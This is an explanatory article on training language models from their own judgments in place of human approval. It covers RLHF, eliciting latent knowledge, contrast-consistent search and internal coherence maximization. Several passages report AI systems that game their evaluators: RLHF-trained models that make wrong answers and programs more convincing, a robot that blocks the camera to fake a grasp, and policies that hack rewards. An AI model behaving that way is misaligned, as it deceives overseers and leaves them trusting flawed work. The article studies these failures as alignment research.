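# Training on a model's own judgments instead of human labels

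## Why replace human approval with the model's own judgment

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Developers first pretrain it on an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. During pretraining, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. A model with only this training is called a base model.

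A base model continues text, and continuing a question is often different from answering it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

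Much of that further training is fine-tuning: more adjustment of the same weights, on a far smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. In the simplest version people write good answers and the model learns to predict them. But for many tasks a good answer is hard to write and fairly easy to recognise, so developers also collect judgments. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. An early version appeared in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), where a person compared pairs of short segments of an agent's behaviour, and the agent's goal was to produce behaviour that the person preferred while asking as few questions as possible. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the idea to OpenAI's GPT-3 in three steps that became the standard recipe:

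1. Hired contractors, 40 in all, wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on a set of about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked several of the model's answers. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings. It gives each answer a single number r, and the usual way to fit it is to set the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B equal to σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
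3. On some 31,000 further prompts, with no human labels at all, the model produced answers, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning shifted the weights toward answers with higher scores. The model in training at this stage is called the policy.

Labellers preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time, and they preferred even its 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that they had aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers. They also measured success mainly by labellers' ratings.

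### Approval and intent

Approval is a person's favourable judgment of an output. Intent is what the person who gave the task wants done, including that the output be free of anything they would object to if they knew about it. For example, someone asks for a function that splits a bill among any number of people. The reviewer tests it on two round sums, gets the right shares and approves it. But the function drops a cent whenever the sum does not divide evenly, so the accounts slowly stop adding up. The reviewer sincerely approved a program that does not do what they wanted, and training based only on that approval would reward it as much as a correct one.

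The reward model's score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the intended behavior, and is two steps removed from it. The score predicts human approval, and approval tracks the intended behavior only to the extent that the reviewer can recognize it.

In ordinary software work the distance between passing a check and doing what someone wanted turns out to be large. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by a group that evaluates AI systems, four active maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes for a benchmark that grades such changes with automatic tests. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, the maintainers would have turned away roughly half of the solutions that passed. Their possible reasons ranged from a failure of the core function to damage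 elsewhere in the code and poor quality. (A maintainer's verdict is itself approval, of course, only much better informed than a test suite.)

Training on human approval can also teach a system to look successful without doing the task. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It instead learned to put its manipulator between the object and the camera, which tricked the evaluators into thinking it was grasping the object. The researchers had to notice this before they could fix it by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

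### What happened when evaluators could not check

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) looked for the same effect in language models. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers trained models of about 7 billion parameters with RLHF. They used two different reward models for the reading task and rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. Then 35 readers and 10 programming students judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes per answer or ten per program.

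Approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points across the three set-ups, while correctness barely moved. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted the wrong output more often after training. The rate rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent with one reward model for the reading task, from 46.7 to 70.2 percent with the other, and from 29.6 to 47.9 percent on programs. Wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote before training, but afterward a wrong program could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests.

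A later audit weakens the evidence from the reading task. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the code and found that the reward models had seen only the question, the two answers and the argument, never the story. The pipeline also cut the stories so short that in roughly 86 to 88 percent of examples the policy could not have worked out the answer. Because neither network could tell right answers from wrong ones, training could mainly improve plausibility. When the auditors supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model with a longer context, RLHF raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. They reran one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. The programming task had a milder version of the same fault, with about a third of the prompts cut, and they did not retrain on it.

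In a response printed with the critique by Chandna and colleagues, the original authors said that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model, because real people short of time cannot check long documents either. The paper had not mentioned this. The exchange still does not rule out a narrower claim, that training on approval may well improve answers when the evaluator can check them, but otherwise can improve little except their persuasiveness. Preventing the evaluator from checking was artificial for a story that fits on a few pages, but it is realistic for work that nobody has the time or skill to check, which is the case that worries people.

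Other evidence also suggests that answers can win more approval while becoming less candid. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80 percent. On one of the benchmarks, empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (true statements chosen to mislead) also all became more frequent.

### The premise: the model already has the concept

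When people cannot supply a reliable training signal, the model itself may be able to. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) argues that training on human ratings can leave in place errors that the raters miss. It traces this problem to the training objective, so a bigger model probably won't fix it. But truth is a useful feature for many tasks, including predicting text, so ordinary training may already have produced an internal representation of it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) makes the same claim for mathematical correctness and helpfulness, and infers that later training only needs to draw out these concepts, not teach them. The paper's term for doing this without labelled examples is "unsupervised elicitation".

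Some of the best early support for the premise comes from an experiment that kept the labels but made them bad. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reasoned that a model able to write complicated code should also have some grasp of whether the code follows the instructions. They took strong base models, up to GPT-4, and fine-tuned them on labels from a much weaker model. The student might simply have learned to copy its teacher, mistakes included. To measure how far it did better than that, they defined

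performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher),

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is the same strong model after training on correct labels. A student no better than its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. On language tasks, GPT-4 with a teacher at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered around half of the gap, and nearly 80 percent once the researchers added a training term that favours confident predictions. The labels did not contain that extra accuracy, so it must have come from the student.

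Recovery was particularly poor, however, when the task was to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer, the task closest to intent among those tested. The researchers also pointed out that pretraining text is full of human-level performance, which may make human-level skills artificially easy to draw out compared with knowledge that no one has written down. Lambert, who calls a broader version of the premise the elicitation theory of post-training, now thinks it likely to hold only for light fine-tuning, not for the long reinforcement learning runs behind the leading models.

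### The direct translator and the human simulator

Even if a model has the relevant information, training may not get it out. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is the classic statement of this problem and predates most of the methods for solving it. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One network, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The actions are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge the predicted footage. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, but others lose it and leave the camera showing a picture of it. The predictor must represent the tampering internally, since otherwise it could not have predicted the faked picture.

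The obvious remedy is to add a reporter, a part of the network that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can label simple cases, where they are sure what happened, and train the reporter on those. But two very different reporters would fit those labels perfectly. One, a direct translator, converts the predictor's representation of what is in the vault into human terms. The other, a human simulator, computes what a person would believe after seeing only the footage and the actions.

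The translator's answer is a function T(z) of the predictor's internal state z, and the simulator's is a function H(v) of the footage and actions v. On every training case, T(z) = H(v) = the human label, so the two have identical loss and the data give no reason to expect one over the other. They differ only when someone has hacked the camera, in which case the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". If the labellers sometimes make mistakes, the simulator fits the labels better than the translator because it reproduces those mistakes.

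*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that a reporter can become a "human simulator" without any motive to please, despite what the name suggests. On that reading the failure is structural, because reasoning from the footage, roughly as a person would, may be simpler for the reporter than decoding a huge predictor that works in unfamiliar concepts.

It is also hard to design a training method that rules out the simulator. In early 2022 Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, offered prizes for methods that would do so. Its *ELK prize results* groups most of the 197 proposals by the counterexamples that defeat them. One group would reward a reporter for giving answers that vary with the predictor's internal state, since the simulator gives the same answer whether the diamond is safe or only looks safe on camera. But a simulator could pass this test by using that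 state as a random seed to choose among the possible worlds that fit the footage, so its answers would vary but still be wrong.

Training without human labels removes the labellers' mistakes, which are one thing that pushes a model toward predicting what people would say instead of judging what is right. The model could still learn to imitate people, because a base model is trained on text that people wrote and may well represent what they would say about an answer as well as whether the answer is right. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues expected representations of human behaviour to be prominent in future, more capable models, which would make imitation an easier mistake to make than it was in their experiments.

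### Five places to look for a signal

A program that checks answers against a stored key still depends on people, because someone has to supply a new key for each new task. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) therefore counts this kind of scoring as human supervision. In the proposals below, the model itself judges each answer.

| Source of the signal | How it works | Example |
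|---|---|---|
| Activations | A small classifier reads a true-or-false verdict from the network's internal numbers, under the rule that a statement and its negation must get opposite verdicts. | Contrast-Consistent Search |
| Coherent labels | A search looks for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label well from all the others. | Internal Coherence Maximization |
| Critique under principles | The model criticises and compares answers by reference to a short list of written principles. | Constitutional AI |
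| Self-scores | The model grades its own answers, and training favours the ones with high grades. | Self-rewarding language models |
| Agreement among samples | The model answers the same question many times, and training rewards the most common answer. | Majority-vote rewards |

In all of these methods, a person still writes the principles, states the consistency rule or describes the task. Wen, Ankner and colleagues say in *Unsupervised Elicitation* that their coherence method still needs a task description or a set of principles from a human. But the model now decides the individual cases, which raises three questions about every method in the table.

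The signal may not pick out correct answers. They tend to be coherent and to agree with one another, but so do popular misconceptions, and so would accurate predictions of what a hurried reviewer believes.

A reward signal can rank a fixed set of answers well and still fail once a policy is trained to maximise it. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that policies drifted toward reward hacking during prolonged training on rewards computed from a model's own outputs, meaning they raised the measured reward without doing the task better.

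A model can represent the right verdict without acting on it. A base model, for example, may produce wrong answers when its prompt is already full of them. So even if a method finds the concept and training preserves it, the finished model could still write the function that loses the cent.

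## Reading true-or-false judgments from a model's activations

A model can represent the right verdict without giving it, so some methods use its activations instead of its answers. Activations are the numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes a text, and a probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. Researchers usually train probes on labelled examples, which brings back the human judgments that a self-generated signal is supposed to replace. *Discovering Latent Knowledge* (Burns et al., 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels by using the rule that a statement and its negation must get opposite verdicts.

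CCS produces true-or-false judgments without changing the model's weights. A developer could then use these judgments as labels or rewards. The studies below test whether the judgments are correct but do not train a policy on them.

### How contrast-consistent search works

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻).
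2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations at the last token of each, typically in the final layer. Each text yields a long list of numbers, φ(x).
3. Average the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtract that average from each of them, then do the same for the "No" texts. Two things distinguish the members of a pair: their last word, and which of them is true. The subtraction is meant to remove the last word, which a probe could otherwise simply detect.
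4. Fit a linear probe, p(x) = σ(θ·φ(x) + b). The weights θ define a direction in the space of activations, b is a constant, and p(x) is meant to be the probability that x is true.

Fitting means adjusting θ and b to minimise a loss, averaged over all the pairs:

L = (p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The consistency term is the squared difference, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always output 0.5 would meet this condition without distinguishing true from false, so the confidence term, the squared minimum of the two probabilities, penalises any pair in which neither probability is close to 0.

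Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No". The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, for a loss of 0.05. If it gave 0.5 to both, the loss would be 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. CCS then averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), here 0.9 and 0.8, to get 0.85. This is above 0.5, so the verdict is "yes".

Swapping the two probabilities leaves the loss at 0.05 but changes the average to 0.15, so the verdict becomes "no". The loss can therefore sort statements into two groups, but it can't determine which group is the true one. Burns and colleagues scored both assignments against the correct answers and reported the better one. In an appendix, they also describe a way to identify the true group without labels. If two statements fall into opposite groups, one is true and the other is false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement and joining them with "or"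 gives a true one. The true group is the one that the "or" statements fall into, provided the model can handle such combinations.

A person still writes the questions and chooses the wording that turns them into statements. In the published tests, a person also uses labels to decide which direction of the probe means "true".

### What the probes scored

Burns and colleagues tested CCS with six language models, all small by current standards, on ten datasets covering sentiment, topics, reading comprehension and common sense. They compared it with each model's own answers, after shifting the threshold so that the two possible answers came out equally often. CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy, against 67.2 percent for the models' answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels on the same activations. These averages exclude one model, T0, whose training had included nine of the ten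 datasets. CCS was more accurate than the model's own answers with Google's T5 (71.5 versus 58.8 percent), but about two points less accurate with RoBERTa.

A CCS probe fitted only to Amazon product reviews did about as well on the other datasets as probes fitted to each of them, which suggests that CCS had found something not specific to one task.

Another of their experiments tests more directly whether a model can represent the right verdict and give the wrong one. They put several absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. UnifiedQA may have still represented the right verdicts when it answered wrongly, but the strange text may also have only confused it, since most of the other models withstood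 the absurd prefix and a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect to the absurd one. The result also depended on which activations they used. When CCS used those from the decoder, the part of the model that writes the answer, its accuracy fell almost as much as that of the answers.

The method did much worse on harder tasks. In the appendix to *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen and colleagues report that CCS reached 67 percent accuracy on GSM8K (whether a solution to a school mathematics problem is correct), 63 percent on TruthfulQA (whether an answer is true, for questions that invite common misconceptions) and 53 percent on Alpaca (which of two replies is more helpful and harmless). These figures are optimistic because each is the best result over all layers and both directions of the probe. Models fine-tuned on the golden labels reached 78 percent on GSM8K and 92 percent on TruthfulQA,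 and those fine-tuned on human preference labels reached 65.5 percent on Alpaca. CCS was barely better than chance on Alpaca, which is the closest of the three tasks to judging what people want.

Results on a single model can vary just as widely. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) reports fitting CCS probes to Llama-2-7b from 30 random starting points on each of nine datasets. Accuracy was 99 or 100 percent on simple comparisons and facts about cities, but 54 percent on a test of whether one text follows from another. On some datasets with intermediate accuracy, the result depended heavily on the starting point.

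### Other features satisfy the same rule

The argument for CCS was that few features of a text other than its truth would flip between a statement and its negation. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that the loss does not distinguish truth from any other way of dividing the questions into two groups. If h(q) is any rule that assigns each question a 1 or a 0, a probe that outputs p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q) has zero loss on every pair.

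For instance, let h be 1 when a question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. "Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters, so p(x⁺) = 1 and p(x⁻) = 0. The consistency term is (1 − (1 − 0))² = 0, the confidence term is min(1, 0)² = 0, and the verdict is "yes". "Are cats birds?" has 12 letters, so it also gets a confident "yes" with zero loss. When the number of letters is odd, the two outputs are swapped and the loss is still zero. A probe that only counts letters therefore achieves the lowest possible loss.

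Their second theorem extends this to imperfect probes. For any probe and any set of questions, replacing each output p with 1 − p on those questions reverses the verdicts but does not change the loss. The theorem uses a version of the loss that the researchers corrected to treat probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike.

These proofs show that such probes exist in principle, but not that a linear function of a real model's activations could count letters, or that training would find one that did. But if different features can achieve the same loss, the loss alone can't explain why CCS ever finds truth. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the probe picks up whichever feature is most prominent in the activations, and they tested this by adding prominent features of their own.

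The researchers first tested the probes on film reviews, using Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. Each contrast pair contained the same review twice, labelled positive in one text and negative in the other. The researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of the prompts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest, then trained 50 probes that differed only in their starting weights. The probes classified the reviews well without the extra words, but adding them reduced accuracy on sentiment to 50 percent, which is chance. A substantial number of the probes instead identified the inserted word with 100 percent accuracy. Two standard clustering methods, which don't use the consistency rule, failed in the same way. A probe trained with labels could still detect the sentiment, so the activations still contained that information.

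Examples in real datasets rarely end in "Banana", so the next experiment inserted an opinion instead. The prompt included a description of Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, followed by her opinion of the review, randomly set to positive or negative. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion accurately but predicted the review's actual sentiment poorly. The effect was weaker in a version of T5 fine-tuned to follow instructions, but a similar pattern appeared when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion five times.

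In a subtler version, the prompt never gave Alice's opinion on the text in question. It showed her classifying other texts by topic, correctly except when the topic was a company, because she was an anti-capitalist and avoided the word. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer. They did fairly well on other topics, so the failure was specific to Alice's view of companies. The clustering methods mostly kept to the correct topic this time. This result is therefore weaker evidence against unsupervised probing as a whole, but it still counts against CCS, because whether a probe found the truth or a character's opinion depended on its random starting weights.

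Farquhar and colleagues expect methods that come after CCS to have the same problem. Adding more rules of logic would probably exclude "Banana" and "Shed", but a character's beliefs can obey those rules too. For example, someone who believes that the Earth is flat also denies that it is round. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict internet text, so the researchers doubt Burns's argument that truth-like features are few enough to list and check. They hypothesize that a model's own knowledge will remain hard to distinguish from the beliefs of someone it can simulate. This resembles the human simulator problem in Christiano, Cotra and Xu's vault example.

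The experiments do not show that the probes found a representation of Alice's beliefs, as the researchers acknowledge. When Alice's opinion is in the prompt, a feature that only registers whether her word ("positive" or "negative") matches the final word would produce the same results.

### Removing the distracting feature

An inserted word can mislead the probe even though it appears in both members of a pair and should cancel out. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) suggests that this happens because models represent combinations of features as well as single ones. For example, one direction in the activations might have the value +1 when "positive" occurs with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations.

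| Inserted word | Final label | Original value | After subtracting the mean for that label | After subtracting the mean for that label among prompts with the same word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | positive | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Banana | negative | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Shed | positive | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Shed | negative | +1 | +1 | 0 |

Each word appears in half of the "positive" texts, so their mean along this direction is zero, and subtracting it, as CCS does, changes nothing. The two texts in every pair then have opposite values, as they would if the direction represented truth, but which text has the positive value depends on the inserted word.

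The last column shows cluster normalisation, which is meant to fix this problem. It averages the two activations of each pair, which cancels what differs between them and keeps what they share, such as the inserted word. A clustering algorithm groups the pairs by these averages. The method then subtracts a separate mean for each label within each group, which removes the distracting feature. Information about truth remains because each group should contain both questions whose right answer is "positive" and questions whose right answer is "negative".

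When the prompts contained random words, cluster normalisation raised the accuracy of CCS on Mistral-7B from 53 to 77 percent, compared with 94 percent for a probe trained with labels. When they contained Alice's opinion, it raised accuracy from 56 to 77 percent, compared with 85 percent for a probe trained with labels. Laurito and colleagues also found that the distractions generally had less effect than the earlier experiments had suggested. They could not reproduce the result about companies on any of the three models they tried.

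The method depends on the averages containing no information about the right answer. If they did, the algorithm might group together all the questions whose answer is "positive", and the subtraction would then remove the information about truth just as it removes the information about "Banana". Laurito and colleagues think the assumption holds in practice but say it needs more study.

A larger gap shows up when nobody has inserted a distraction. They asked Mistral-7B about claims that play on common misconceptions, once plainly and once with an introduction saying that a careful Professor Smith would answer. Ordinary CCS scored 66 percent with the plain prompt and 76 percent with the professor, and with cluster normalisation the figures were 65 and 76 percent. A probe that reads what the model knows should not improve because the prompt mentions a professor. The researchers accordingly claim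 a remedy for distracting features and none for the confusion between knowledge and simulated knowledge. (More recently, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found neither CCS nor any other method they tried reliable on datasets built to be harder in these and other ways.)

### Changing what the probe optimises

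Other researchers kept the contrast pairs and replaced the loss. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, noticed that the averaging step gives "yes" exactly when p(x⁺) is greater than p(x⁻), which comes down to θ·(φ(x⁺) − φ(x⁻)) > 0. The verdict depends only on the displacement from one member of the pair to the other. Their loss therefore looks directly for a direction along which the two members lie far apart while the midpoints of the pairs stay close together:

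L = (λ − 1)·D + λ·M

D is the mean squared distance between the two members of each pair along the probe's direction, M measures how far the pairs' midpoints spread along it, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between D and M. The new loss averaged 75.6 percent over five datasets, compared with 71.1 percent for CCS. But the researchers chose λ using labels, which gave the new loss an advantage that an unsupervised method would not have.

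Even directions picked at random averaged 64 percent in the same tests. Fry and colleagues conclude that performance depends mostly on the contrast pairs and rather little on the exact loss. They also advise against treating the outputs as probabilities. On one reading-comprehension dataset, a probe on UnifiedQA's encoder gave confident outputs but was right 52 percent of the time, while a probe on the decoder gave outputs close to 0.5 and was right 98 percent of the time. Using such scores as a reward, or keeping only the confident ones as labels, could therefore favour the worse probe.

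Schouten and Bloem removed each term of the CCS loss in turn, on five datasets where the full method worked well. Accuracy stayed between 81 and 100 percent without the consistency term, which expresses the logic of negation, but fell to between 60 and 70 percent without the confidence term, which was supposed only to rule out answers of 0.5. Their explanation is that outputs near 0 or 1 require activations that lie far out along the probe's direction, which pulls the probe toward directions where the activations vary a lot. This would also help explain why CCS picks up inserted words and prominently stated opinions.

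They then restated the search as an eigenproblem, a standard calculation that returns exact directions without a random start. It looks for directions along which the members of each pair oppose one another, relative to how much the activations vary along those directions overall. Accuracy was similar to that of CCS. The calculation also scores each direction by how strongly it separates the pairs. On the datasets where CCS had been unreliable, no single direction stood out, which is a useful warning sign that requires no labels. But even when one direction stands out clearly, it may reflect something about Alice rather than whether the statements are true.

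### Models trained to give false answers

Models trained to answer falsely provide better evidence that truth can be read separately from a model's answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight pretrained models on each of 12 datasets. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". (This Alice, unlike the one in the film-review experiments, is always right.) In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 31 + 25 = 66 and rejects 56.

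The researchers trained probes on prompts with Alice and applied them to prompts with Bob. They measured how reliably each probe scored true examples above false ones, and expressed the result as a share of the gap between a probe trained to reproduce Bob's errors and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. In the middle layers, the best probe recovered 89 percent of the gap. When they trained it only on easy questions and tested it on Bob's hardest ones, it still recovered 75 percent. In layers closer to the output, probes were more likely to match the answer the model was about to give. The models evidently contained a representation of the right answer that did not depend on whose name was in the prompt.

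The best probe, however, had learned from labels. CCS recovered 54 percent of the gap on Bob's hard questions when it trained on Alice's easy ones, and 15 percent when it trained on all the examples together, as its inventors intended. Even these figures relied on labels to decide which direction meant "true". Mallen and colleagues conclude that CCS gains nothing directly from being unsupervised. But they found that a CCS probe that worked well on Alice's prompts usually also worked on Bob's, whereas a labelled probe could do well on Alice's prompts and then, especially in a late layer, reproduce Bob's errors on his.

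One practical lesson is to use labels where people can be sure of them and hope that the probe carries over to cases where they cannot. This requires identifying cases in which both the labels and the model's behaviour are trustworthy. The light fine-tuning may also have made the task easier. When the researchers retrained all the weights instead of a small added set, the best probe's recovery on hard questions fell from 76 to 69 percent in the models they compared. The truth might be even harder to recover from a model that had learned to mislead over a much longer training run.

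These experiments also cannot distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator, because Mallen and colleagues needed questions with known answers to score a probe, and a translator and a simulator give the same answers to those questions.

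## Labelling a training set by internal coherence

The rule behind CCS relates only the two halves of a contrast pair, so a probe that counts letters can satisfy it. Internal coherence maximization (ICM) has a stricter requirement that the labels on a whole dataset should be predictable from one another. Wen and colleagues published the method in June 2025 and revised their paper in January 2026. ICM uses a base model's ordinary predictions instead of its activations, and produces labels that a developer can train on as though people had written them.

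Every example ends with "I think this Claim is", which the model completes with "True" or "False". The claim might be that a solution to a mathematics problem is correct, or that response A is more helpful and harmless than response B.

### Scoring a set of labels

A base model picks up patterns from its prompt. Given twenty claims with labels and a twenty-first without one, it tends to continue whatever rule the first twenty seem to follow. ICM uses this tendency as a measuring instrument. For each example, the algorithm puts all the other examples and their labels into the prompt and records the probability that the model gives to the example's current label. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the mutual predictability of the set:

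P = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples)

Here xᵢ is an example and yᵢ is its label. The logarithm of a probability is 0 when the model is certain and negative otherwise, so P is never above 0, and it comes close to 0 when the model can confidently infer every label from the rest. (*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) compares P to a shortcut from statistics, a cheap stand-in for the probability of all the labels taken together.)

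Labels can also be predictable simply because they are all the same. If every claim in the prompt is labelled "True", the model will predict "True" for the next claim, whatever it is about. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with a related method that jointly scores many solutions to mathematics problems. The score could become spuriously high when every solution had the same label.

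ICM therefore subtracts a count of contradictions. Let c(i, j) be 1 if the labels on examples i and j contradict each other and 0 if they don't. Then

I = Σᵢ Σⱼ c(i, j)

U = α·P − I

The algorithm tries to maximise the score U, and α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions. Wen and colleagues started every run with α = 50. The rules of logic are simple. Two solutions to the same problem cannot both be correct if their final answers differ, and "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true.

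### Four statements about lying and unit tests

Wen and colleagues illustrate the method with four statements about lying and unit tests, which are short programs that check whether other code works. The version below uses invented wording and invented probabilities:

1. Lying to a user is wrong.
2. Lying to a user is fine.
3. Rigging a unit test so that broken code passes is wrong.
4. Rigging a unit test so that broken code passes is fine.

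The sensible labels are "True", "False", "True", "False". Suppose the model assigns each of these a probability of 0.9 given the other three, but would assign each label 0.95 if all four were "True", because the other three would then all be "True".

| Labels | Probability of each | P | α·P at α = 50 | I | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, false, true, false | 0.90 | −0.421 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
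| All true | 0.95 | −0.205 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

Statements 1 and 2 contradict each other when both are labelled true, and so do statements 3 and 4. The double sum counts each pair in both orders, which makes four contradictions. The absurd labels still score higher, because at α = 50 a small gain in predictability outweighs several contradictions. In this example, α would have to be below about 18.5 for the sensible labels to score higher. Wen and colleagues found that maximising U alone left many contradictions in the labels, so they added a separate step to repair them.

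The four statements also have a third labelling, in which lying and rigging tests are both fine. It contains no contradictions either, and the logical rules exclude only contradictions, so they can't separate it from the sensible labelling. It scores lower only to the extent that the base model assigns it a lower probability, based on training text about lying, cheating and the word "true".

### The search

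A set of N claims has 2ᴺ possible labellings, far too many to try each one. ICM instead builds up a good labelling gradually. Its method is modelled on simulated annealing, a search that at first accepts some changes that make the result worse, and accepts fewer of them later.

1. Pick eight examples at random, give them random labels and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another example. It can be one that already has a label, so the search can correct earlier mistakes, but unlabelled examples with a logical link to labelled ones get priority.
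3. Give it whichever label the model finds more probable after reading all the other labelled examples.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent combination of labels for the two examples involved and choose the one with the highest U.
5. Compare U before and after. If it rose, keep the change. If it fell by an amount d, keep the change with probability exp(−d/T), and otherwise undo it. Then return to step 2.

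The temperature T falls as the search proceeds. At step n it is 10/(1 + 0.99·log n), with a floor of 0.01. The search therefore has a 61 percent chance of accepting a change that lowers U by 5 at the first step, about 6 percent at step 100 and 2 percent at step 1,000.

Starting with eight labelled examples is a compromise. With none, the model can hardly identify the task and performs close to chance, but starting with random labels on every example often traps the search in a bad solution. The eight labels don't have to be right. When Wen and colleagues deliberately made all of them wrong in a test on TruthfulQA with an 8-billion-parameter model, the final accuracy dropped only moderately.

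The order of steps 4 and 5 matters. Suppose the search has labelled several related claims wrongly but consistently, and then reaches a claim that the model labels correctly. The new label contradicts the old ones, so the search would probably reject it if it judged it straight away. By repairing first, the search can change the old labels instead. However, in the published pseudocode a repair takes effect only if it raises U, so a contradictory set with a high enough score could remain. The repair presumably works as well as it does because it happens early, before a long run of "True" has filled the prompt.

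A larger α usually gives better labels but makes the search reject more candidate labels. When the search became too slow, the researchers reduced α to 20 or 30 without checking accuracy.

This version of ICM cannot handle long texts, such as real conversations with an assistant, because all the labelled examples have to fit into the prompt. For those, Wen and colleagues replaced prompting with fine-tuning. The model first labels all the data, which the researchers then divide into several parts. For each part, they train a copy of the model on the labels of all the other parts and use it to relabel that part. Within each group of logically related examples, they keep the model's most confident label and change the rest to be consistent with it. They then merge the parts and repeat the process.

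### Results on four tasks

Wen and colleagues ran ICM on base versions of Llama 3.1, using the 8-billion-parameter model for GSM8K and the 70-billion-parameter model for TruthfulQA and Alpaca. They then fine-tuned the same model on the labels it had produced and tested it on new examples. For comparison, they fine-tuned it on golden labels, which the benchmark treats as correct, or, for Alpaca, on the human labels that came with the training set.

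| Task | Examples in the training set | Accuracy before training | After training on ICM labels | After training on the comparison labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2,560 | 48 | 77.0 | 78.1 (golden) |
| TruthfulQA | 2,560 | 60 | 90.9 | 92.0 (golden) |
| Alpaca | 2,048 | 50 | 68.0 | 65.5 (human) |

All figures are percentages, and those after training are averages over three runs. Chance is about 50 percent. CCS did far worse on all three tasks.

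Each human label in the Alpaca training set came from one annotator, but the researchers scored the models against the majority opinion of four. Models trained on ICM labels were therefore slightly better at predicting what most people approve of than models trained on individual annotators' labels. This is plausibly because individual annotators have lapses and odd tastes that fit no pattern, so ICM cannot reproduce them. But if all four annotators had preferred a response with a hidden fault, the test would have counted that preference as correct.

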